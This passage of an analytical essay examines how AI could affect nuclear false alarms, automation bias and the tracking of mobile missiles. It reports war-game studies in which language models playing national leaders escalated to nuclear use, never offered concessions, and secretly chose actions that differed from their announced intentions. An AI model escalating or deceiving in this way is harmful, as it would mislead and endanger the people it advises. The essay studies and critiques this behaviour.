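The two best-documented American false alarms began in this middle part of the chain, in computers that handled warning data. According to the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America on 9 November 1979, and NORAD took eight minutes to assess the warning. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that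 someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. The satellites and radars had detected no such attack.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained them to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A minicomputer at NORAD converted warning data into messages for other command centres. With no missiles to report, it should have sent a string of zeroes, but it began inserting 2s at random. This happened three times:

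- **28 May.** Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, saw 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A backup command centre saw 9,000. Nobody took any action.
- **3 June.** Strategic Air Command saw 2 missiles, then 200. In under two minutes it ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's command centre also saw 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. Officers called a Threat Assessment Conference, and Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post. The alert ended after 33 minutes.
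- **6 June.** False displays returned despite a software change meant to catch them. Crews started their engines again, but NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the warning. The alert lasted 17 minutes.

Officers suspected an error from the start because their boards displayed the sensor signals alongside the computer's missile counts, and the signals showed nothing. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never displayed the false missiles. The checks worked because people could see data that had not passed through the faulty computer.

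After the third alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command centres opened permanent voice circuits to identify false displays quickly. GAO had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's computers, but the Air Force still accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test-data alarm. By 1985 NORAD had added redundant equipment, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring.

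An AI error in merged data could be harder to spot than the string of random 2s in the 1980 false alarm. A count that jumps from 2 to 200, or shows missiles landing with no explosions, looks wrong to a trained officer. Software trained to produce a coherent picture might turn faulty inputs into a plausible raid, with credible launch sites and flight times and without the oddities that alerted officers in 1980.

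### A decision aid sounds sure

Someone then has to turn the picture into an assessment a leader can use. Software can help by attaching a confidence score, such as 97 percent, but that number may mean much less than it appears to.

Suppose developers test a classifier on signals of which half come from simulated attacks, and find that its 97 percent scores are correct 97 percent of the time, or odds of about 32 to 1. If only one signal in 10,000 comes from an attack in actual service, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.3 percent. The software is working as designed, but its scores are accurate only if attacks are as common as they were in the test. A president with a few minutes to decide could not work this out, and the briefer may not know what the developers assumed.

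Agahi also points out that software may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military knowledge to judge whether one is a threat. In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, Russian operators detected a real rocket, which scientists had launched for research, but thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference, the level at which leaders decide whether to launch. It is the only historical alarm discussed here that reached that level, and Russia's leaders decided not to launch. A better classifier might have recognised the type of rocket, but any classifier would have needed information from outside the sensor to determine why it was there.

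Language models could introduce errors less visibly. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, called them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. He also worries that AI will shape decisions unnoticed, so he wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Models have improved quickly since then, and the criticism that they are brittle may become outdated. His worry about unnoticed influence will stay relevant longer, because staff will use models more as they improve.

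The main barrier here is that an accountable person must state a view. In June 1980, NORAD's officers had to say how much confidence they had in the warnings, whatever the screens showed. This barrier works only if the person has grounds for an opinion besides the software's score, because otherwise they are just passing the score on.

### People act with minutes to spare

People make the launch decision, and some of their response to a warning begins before anyone is sure it is real. In 1980, Strategic Air Command had bomber crews start their engines even though it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers caught on the ground would not survive a real attack. That precaution could be reversed, but a president's advisers face the same pressure to act before they are sure, and automation bias would make it harder for them to question a machine's warning.

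A nuclear launch still depends on a president's spoken order passing down a chain of officers, so no classifier can launch a weapon by itself (Breaking Defense, 2025). An officer can also refuse to believe a warning, as Petrov did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the risk that a state with too much faith in its software might cut the number of watch officers, or that the officers might stay but trust the software too much to object.

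The article also suggests that nuclear war could "easily" have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This seems too strong, because Petrov reported to superiors and did not decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues also place the incident a full level below the Norwegian rocket. If Petrov had believed the alarm, there would have been one fewer barrier to war, and Soviet leaders would have had less time and worse advice when deciding how to respond.

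### From alarms to estimates of accidental war

The famous American alarms are a tiny share of the total. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year between 1977 and 1983, or 999 in all. There were two Threat Assessment Conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four. No Missile Attack Conference is known to have taken place. Operators therefore settled more than 99 percent of the alarms at the first level.

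That is a good record in peacetime. But at the average rate, there would be about eight first-level alarms during a three-week crisis, even if the crisis itself caused no extra ones. This matters if a warning from a single sensor is enough to act on during a crisis.

Barrett and colleagues built these figures into a model of inadvertent nuclear war, in which a US or Russian leader launches missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In the simplest branch, a false alarm must occur, officers must promote it to the top level, and the leader must decide to launch. The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of each later step, then adds up the branches. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input's value from a range.

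| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| First-level alarms per country each year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–83 |
| Chance of launch after a false top-level alarm in calm times | Averages one in three | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
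| Chance of launch after a false top-level alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent | No cases |

The median estimate was a 0.9 percent chance of inadvertent war each year. The mean was 2 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. About half of the average risk came from calm periods, which are safer per day than crises but last far longer. If leaders were assumed never to believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the range became 0.001 to 5 percent.

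If the risk stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of at least one inadvertent war would be 1 percent at the low end of the main range, 36 percent at the median, and 97 percent at the high end. The inputs that affect the result most have the least evidence behind them. The "one in three" figure is based on a single incident and a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The researchers also assumed that Soviet and Russian systems work much like American ones and that alarm rates have not changed since 1983. They warn that some inputs are probably too high, while the model leaves out many ways things could fail. They put more weight on the ranges and trends than on any single figure.

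The model does not include AI, but it helps identify where AI could have an effect. Software could change how many alarms occur, how likely officers are to escalate one, how much time leaders have, and how willing leaders are to believe what they hear. A lower alarm rate would not reduce the estimated risk proportionally. This is due to the model's statistics rather than any finding about officers, since a record with fewer dismissed serious alarms provides less evidence that officers would dismiss the next one.

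### The case for better machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counters that frightening scenarios often assume that armed forces would act against their own interests. Commanders want systems that work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. The difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has slowed its adoption in the United States. The US Air Force planned for a crew on its B-21 bomber, and the general in charge at the time said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

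This is a good argument against the crudest danger, in which a government hands warning or launch to a machine. It is weaker against the chain described here, because people can make every formal decision themselves and still depend on software for the facts. NORAD's experience also suggests some caution about relying on military testing, since the Air Force wanted a reliable warning computer in 1979 but accepted a bad one.

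A stronger argument is that AI could remove errors that people and older machines already make. Scharre and Depp argued in an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), that properly implemented AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. Agahi describes some ways to do this. The Northrop Grumman software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signal with those of known launches, or check sensor readings for patterns that suggest broken equipment.

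The historical alarms give a rough idea of how much this would help. Software that checks for faulty equipment would have had a good chance of catching the random 2s of 1980, though the simpler check installed after 3 June failed three days later. A classifier might have prevented the 1983 alarm if its developers had thought to include enough examples of sunlit clouds. The 1979 test data would have been harder to catch, because people design such data to resemble an attack, and a program examining only the merged picture might well have classified it as genuine. Identifying the type of rocket might have helped in 1995, but the surest remedy was for advance notice from Norway to reach the right people.

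AI might also give leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that faster recognition of a launch could let them think more carefully. In Blair's timeline, only about three minutes pass between detection and the warning teams' report, so faster analysis could save no more than that. Even so, three minutes would be a large gain for a president who has about seven. Faster analysis could not speed up radar confirmation, which comes later because the missiles first have to fly into view.

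Refusing good software is also risky. The same article describes a "trust gap", a period when a technology works better than its users believe. During such a period, officers might ignore a tool that had correctly identified a false alarm. According to the article, though, a little distrust may be useful in missile warning because it keeps people checking.

### Did the safeguards work, or did luck hold?

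Seth Baum, who helped build the 2013 model, has argued that the absence of nuclear war reflects luck and does not prove that deterrence works. In a passage quoted by Vice, he asks what would have happened if the Norwegian rocket had flown during a US-Russian crisis.

The absence of war is weak evidence for either side. At Barrett and colleagues' median risk of 0.9 percent a year, the chance of 40 years without an inadvertent war is about 70 percent. That chance is about 99 percent at the bottom of their range and about 5 percent at the top. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it barely helps distinguish a fairly dangerous system from a very safe one.

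The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are mostly evidence that the safeguards worked. The president never had to make a decision, and in 1980 the officers had specific reasons to doubt the alarms, which the system was designed to give them. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the human safeguards had "worked well", but admitted that he had less confidence in the computers. He also feared that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a real one.

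Luck played a larger part in 1983 and 1995. Relations were tense in 1983, and a different officer might have passed the warning on. In 1995 the alarm reached Russia's top leaders, but they had little reason that year to expect an American attack. Nobody has seen how the safeguards perform when a convincing false alarm arrives during a severe crisis and one sensor is enough for high confidence.

AI could make false alarms easier or harder to catch, depending on how armed forces install it. During the false alarm of June 1980, officers could compare the computer's missile count with the sensor signals on the same board. If a single picture merged by AI replaces those signals, officers will have less reason to doubt what they see. Showing the AI picture beside the signals would keep the check that worked in 1980 and add another.

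## Measuring how people and AI models judge in a nuclear crisis

In June 1980 the officers trusted the sensor signals on their boards over the computer's missile count. Psychologists have tested how often people catch a machine's error this way, though with students and survey respondents rather than watch officers. More recently, researchers have had language models play national leaders to see how readily the models turn to nuclear weapons, which gives some idea of what a machine's output might be in a crisis.

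### Students with an unreliable assistant

In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran what became a standard experiment on automation bias, using a simple flight simulator and 80 student volunteers. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required pressing a button. There were 100 such events in just over an hour.

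Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for six others it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid made more errors when it gave wrong recommendations. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and almost a quarter followed all six. In missile warning, missing an unannounced event would mean missing an attack, and following a wrong recommendation would mean acting on a false alarm.

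The students thought the aid's recommendations were right about 82 percent of the time, when they were actually right 94 percent of the time, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain this result. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors.

The aid also raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. An armed force could therefore find in tests that its operators did better with such an aid, and still be worse off in the few cases where the aid fails. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design. The results are more worrying for missile warning, where a single failure could matter more than years of good routine performance.

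These results also qualify the lesson of 1980, because showing officers the raw signals is not enough if the officers are too busy to look at them. The students had accurate instruments on the same screen as the aid, and most still followed the aid when the two disagreed. The joystick task kept them busy, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not they had responded. The officers in 1980 had minutes to respond and could ask colleagues at other command centres.

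Working with a colleague may help less than expected. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Neither ordering students to verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a clear effect. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events.

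Nuclear procedures rely heavily on extra people as a safeguard, but a second officer, like a second sensor, adds little protection if both tend to make the same mistake. Skitka's results suggest that two people sharing an aid may make the same mistake. Her pairs only loosely resemble a command post crew, though, because the second student shared the first one's screen, had arithmetic problems to solve and could not press the buttons. An officer at another site with a separate data feed, as NORAD had in 1980, should be a much better check.

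The students also had only about ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake beyond course credit. Trained officers might do better, but professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias in a companion simulation at NASA, so expertise does not seem to remove the problem. The students saw a dozen failures in about an hour, whereas a watch officer might go years without seeing one.

### Does knowing about AI help?

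Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then got a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

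The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot can better tell when to rely on it.

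The evidence for that last step is thin, because only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching can also be a good use of the advice, as when someone replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The results for respondents who had done badly in practice rounds are more telling. The share of their switches that were improvements rose with their knowledge of AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

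Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to show that the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its bad advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

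Military education may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it because the cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots were widespread. Cadets are also future officers in their early twenties, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging whether a country is under attack.

Even the civilians followed bad advice far less often than Skitka's students, who did so about two-thirds of the time. This may be because people in the aircraft task commit to an answer before they get the machine's advice, while Skitka's students got the advice first, as users of warning software normally would. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that the cadets' 8 percent may be too low for a command post.

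The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. In about 45 percent of the rounds, members of both groups kept their own answer after the AI had given a correct one. This is a loose measure of distrust, because some of them may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of how distrust can kill. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The nuclear equivalent would be officers overruling software that has correctly identified a research rocket.

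Very reliable software may make the opposite error more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Good missile-warning software would be right nearly every day for years. The frequent first-level alarms that Barrett and colleagues counted gave American operators regular practice in doubting the machine. Operators would lose most of that practice if an AI filter removed most of those alarms.

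### Language models as national leaders

In these experiments, people reacted to errors that researchers had planted. Researchers studying language models have instead examined what advice the models give on their own. In war games published in 2024 by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, models tended to escalate and could be more aggressive than human experts. Later studies have added newer models, longer contests, real countries and repeated questioning.

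In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a side was making nuclear moves, an "accident" had a 5 to 15 percent chance of pushing its action one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

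In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of games. That figure may be too high, because it appears to count every option from the first nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats against cities. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level.

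| Model | Level of tactical use or above | Level of threats against cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three events. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly.

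GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six of eight matches. In one of these games, it played with restraint for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Tests using only the open-ended games would have made it seem cautious. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, as Payne acknowledges, so the effect of time pressure alone is uncertain.

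### How the rules can produce escalation

Payne's scoring gave the models good reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A player that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. A side won outright if its lead grew large enough, and in games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

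Under another rule, threats against cities earned their full value in territory only if one side had already used a nuclear weapon. The rule makes some sense as a way of separating bluffs from serious threats, but it also meant that a player whose threats were achieving little could gain their full value by using a weapon.

The scenario briefings pushed in the same direction. In one, Payne told each model that its allies would defect if it backed down. In another, he told each that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack, that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and that success required decisive nuclear action. Two of the three cases of all-out war came from this second scenario. It resembles the fear of being disarmed, except that the models were told as fact that their forces were vulnerable and an attack was coming, which a real government would have to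 judge for itself. Their response is therefore poor evidence of what a model would advise a frightened government with ambiguous intelligence.

The rules only partly explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario for 40 turns, neither did more than hint that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini escalated much further in the same scenario. Payne's percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games, and all three developers have since released newer models.

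### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), released in August 2026, has no opponent or score. It contains 151 short scenarios, 76 of which concern a crisis or conflict involving a nuclear-armed state. In these, a model recommends one of five actions, with no correct answer: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

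The team tested eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers across all topics.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

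Which country a model was advising affected its rate of nuclear threats and use more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since Pakistan, for instance, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding statements that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. These statements made no statistically significant difference for the other five models.

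The models often gave different answers to the same prompt when only the order of the options changed. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models.

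Nuclear use appeared in under 2 percent of answers but in 95 percent of Payne's games, partly because each game involved many choices. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made some 32 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, his briefings, how each side reacted to the other's moves, and his broad definition of use. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap.

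The benchmark has its own distortions. Its menu of five actions leaves out private messages, conditional offers and requests for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The benchmark also lacks answers from human experts, so the results do not show whether the models are more or less aggressive than the officials they might advise.

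Neither study tested a model on warning data. A language model's readiness to threaten nuclear force is not evidence of how well it would read an infrared signal, and a classifier that mistakes sunlight for a missile launch doesn't make decisions about escalation. The experiments can instead inform the use of language models to assess a crisis or draft options.

### Would a leader listen?

Many people would say that none of this matters, because no leader would defer to a machine on nuclear use. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make the decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. The West Point results also offer some support, since the cadets rejected most of the bad advice they received on a far less serious matter.

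The answer to this objection is Shanahan's point that AI can shape what leaders know without their noticing. Jensen and colleagues have the same concern about the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving parts of judgment "deeper into the system" instead of replacing the human decision.

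The inconsistency seen in the benchmark would be hard to notice in that setting. An aide who asks a model once for possible responses to a crisis gets one answer and cannot see that a second might have added or removed a nuclear threat. If the aide passes on the first answer, the options the leader considers depend partly on chance.

This influence would probably be weakest in the final minutes, when an American president would choose among war plans that officers had prepared long before. It could be stronger in the preceding days, when staff write assessments of the enemy's intentions. A slanted assessment could make a later false alarm more convincing.

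We don't know how much AI-written assessments influence experienced officials, because none of these experiments gave them one and checked whether it changed their decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave such studies to future work. The objection is persuasive about the launch order itself, but much less so about the assessments that come before it, because Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it made mistakes and thought it was worse than it was.

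## Testing whether AI can find mobile missiles and submarines

The fear of being disarmed can cause a war even if it is unfounded, but how it could be reduced depends on whether it is justified. Evidence might eventually calm the fear if AI cannot find hidden forces, but if it can, the fear is justified and only a change in the forces would remove it. What the sensors and weapons can do is a separate question from what Chinese and Russian analysts believe.

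The experts whom RAND brought together in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. According to Geist and Lohn, a group made up mainly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought that the owner of those forces could prevent this by exploiting the weaknesses of machine learning. The answer depends heavily on the type of force, because finding a missile truck has little in common with finding a submarine.

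### What it takes to destroy a launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five tasks in order. Failing at any one of them saves the launcher.

| Task | Where AI helps | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect something | Choosing where to point satellites and drones | Cloud, tunnels, and flying over defended territory |
| Identify it as a launcher | Searching images far faster than people can | Decoys and camouflage |
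| Keep track of it | Combining images, radar and intercepted signals | Gaps when the launcher goes under cover |
| Pass on its location | Cutting out human handling | Jammed or broken communications |
| Strike before it moves | Guidance that recognises the target on arrival | The weapon's flight time |

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how the middle of this chain might speed up. Drones could watch launchers continuously, and algorithms could merge data from many sources quickly enough to track the launchers in near real time.

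Better software could greatly improve the identification of missile launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks of similar size. A program that recognises 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the trucks for launchers would produce about 1,100 targets, only 99 of them real. If it mistook only one truck in 10,000, there would be about ten false targets, and the list would be usable. In 2018 Geist and Lohn called the necessary recognition and sensor fusion "forbiddingly difficult". Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so this is probably the most outdated part of their assessment.

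The launchers' owner can lengthen the target list again with decoys. If it put out 500 dummy launchers and half of them fooled the software, the attacker would have 250 more targets to hit. Geist and Lohn also describe subtler tricks. A state could behave in peacetime in ways that teach the enemy's software false patterns, then act differently in a crisis. Or it could alter what the sensors see. Researchers have made image classifiers give wrong answers with changes too small for people to notice, but doing this to a real truck, seen by unknown sensors from unknown angles, should be harder than doing it to a digital picture.

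Some of the RAND participants preferred to attack the sensors and communications rather than the AI. That might work well in a war, but it would be dangerous in a crisis, because a state that blinds a rival's satellites looks as though it is about to attack.

### Why a few minutes matter so much

An attacker who knows a launcher's exact location at the moment of firing may still miss, because the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. If the launcher can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the delay between firing and impact. The circle's area grows with the square of that delay. The table assumes an illustrative speed of 30 kilometers an hour.

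| Minutes since the last sighting | Farthest the launcher could have gone | Area to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 sq km |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 sq km |
| 12 | 6 km | 113 sq km |
| 30 | 15 km | 707 sq km |

Suppose people take 20 minutes to study an image and pass on the location, and the missile takes another ten to arrive. If AI cuts the 20 minutes to two, the total delay falls from 30 minutes to 12, and the area shrinks to less than a sixth of what it was. This is a huge gain, but even instant analysis would leave the ten-minute flight and 79 square kilometers. (A launcher that has to stay on one road is easier to hit, because the stretch of road to cover grows only in proportion to the delay.)

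In RAND's model, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher if ten minutes passed between the last update on its location and impact. American Trident submarine missiles carry both types. Even with excellent tracking, a strike on 100 launchers would take 300 W88s or 500 W76s. An attacker firing accurate nuclear cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two per launcher. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough.

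AI's usefulness against mobile missiles on land depends on where the attacker's weapons are. An attacker could shorten the flight by moving its weapons near the launchers, but the other side would probably see them arrive and be extremely alarmed. Geist and Lohn add that the chance to strike would last only minutes, which would put pressure on the attacker to take it. The attacker could instead update the target's location while the weapon is in flight, leaving the launcher less time to move before impact. This works only if the tracking continues, the message gets through and the weapon can still change course.

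### Destroying nearly all of them

An attacker who fears retaliation cares less about the average result than about whether anything survives. The next table shows what happens to 100 launchers if each one's fate is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
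| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column is the chance in the first column raised to the 100th power. At 95 percent, the attacker is very likely to succeed against any single launcher but will almost certainly miss at least one. Even 95 percent is hard to reach, because the attacker has to succeed at all five tasks. If each task succeeds 99 percent of the time, all five succeed about 95 percent of the time.

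Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the entire attack would rely on the same software, satellites and communications, so failures would tend to happen together. Suppose the system works 96 percent of the time, and then has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The other 4 percent of the time, a jammed link or an unfamiliar kind of camouflage makes it miss every launcher. Each launcher still faces about a 95 percent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still about five. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 35 percent, and there is a 4 percent chance that all 100 survive.

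The same system can therefore terrify the defender, who sees a one-in-three chance of losing everything, and still seem unreliable to the attacker. The attacker sees a 4 percent chance of facing the full retaliation, but cannot be sure the figure isn't 20 percent, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real enemy. A defender can reduce its risk by using a variety of hiding places, routes and decoys, so that no single discovery exposes the whole force.

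Analysts also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a leader would not start a war that carried even a small chance of losing a few cities. If that is right, AI would have to be almost perfect at finding missiles and submarines before it made a disarming strike attractive. But a leader who already expects a nuclear war might accept much worse odds.

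### Has hiding stopped working?

The best-known argument that technology favors the attacker predates the current wave of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Lieber's summary is that major advances in weapon accuracy have undercut hardening, and major advances in remote sensing have undercut concealment. Lieber and Press think nuclear states never stopped competing partly because none of them can count on its deterrent lasting. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that the two had been questioning the stability of mutual deterrence for more than ten years.

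"New Era or New Error?" (Snyder and Pelopidas 2018, in *Correspondence*) challenged Lieber and Press's article, and other researchers have since disputed its claim about submarines in detail. Lieber and Press argue persuasively that survival takes constant work, and the Cold War successes in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* support them. But a state that does this work will not necessarily fail, a distinction that RAND's estimates also suggest and the phrase "new era" blurs. Unlike a silo, a moving launcher still benefits from every minute an attack is delayed, and its owner can respond to better sensors with more tunnels and decoys.

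China is the strongest counterexample to the assumption that large states have secure nuclear forces. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and found that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike had been, and remained, far from assured. Wu inferred that China had set a low standard for deterrence. An attacker could probably have destroyed most of the force but could not have been certain of destroying all of it, and Chinese leaders seem to have thought that uncertainty was enough to deter an attack.

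Better tracking would threaten this kind of deterrent more than one with hundreds of likely survivors, because it would directly reduce the uncertainty this deterrent relies on. But Wu's model predates most of China's recent nuclear build-up, including several hundred new missile silos. More silos give an attacker more targets to destroy at once, but they don't hide missiles.

### The 2025 attack on Russia's bombers

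On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed ten. The drones reportedly used AI to help reach their targets if they lost their radio link.

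The attack showed that cheap conventional weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force deep inside a large country. It also showed how an attacker can avoid the flight-time problem. Ukraine's trucks were so close to the bases that the drones needed only minutes to reach them, and Russia did not notice the trucks in time. A state that watches its borders for missile units moving closer might not notice such trucks.

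The attack is very weak evidence that AI can find hidden forces, because the bombers stood in the open at well-known airfields. Ukraine says it spent about a year and a half preparing. It did not have to find a launcher in a forest or follow one to a tunnel, and it left Russia's silo missiles and submarines untouched. Mobile launchers would be similarly exposed only while in their garrisons, where Russia and China keep most of them in peacetime.

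### Listening for a submarine

Searchers detect a submerged submarine mainly by the sound of its machinery and propeller. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up this sound without emitting any. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, but the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo.

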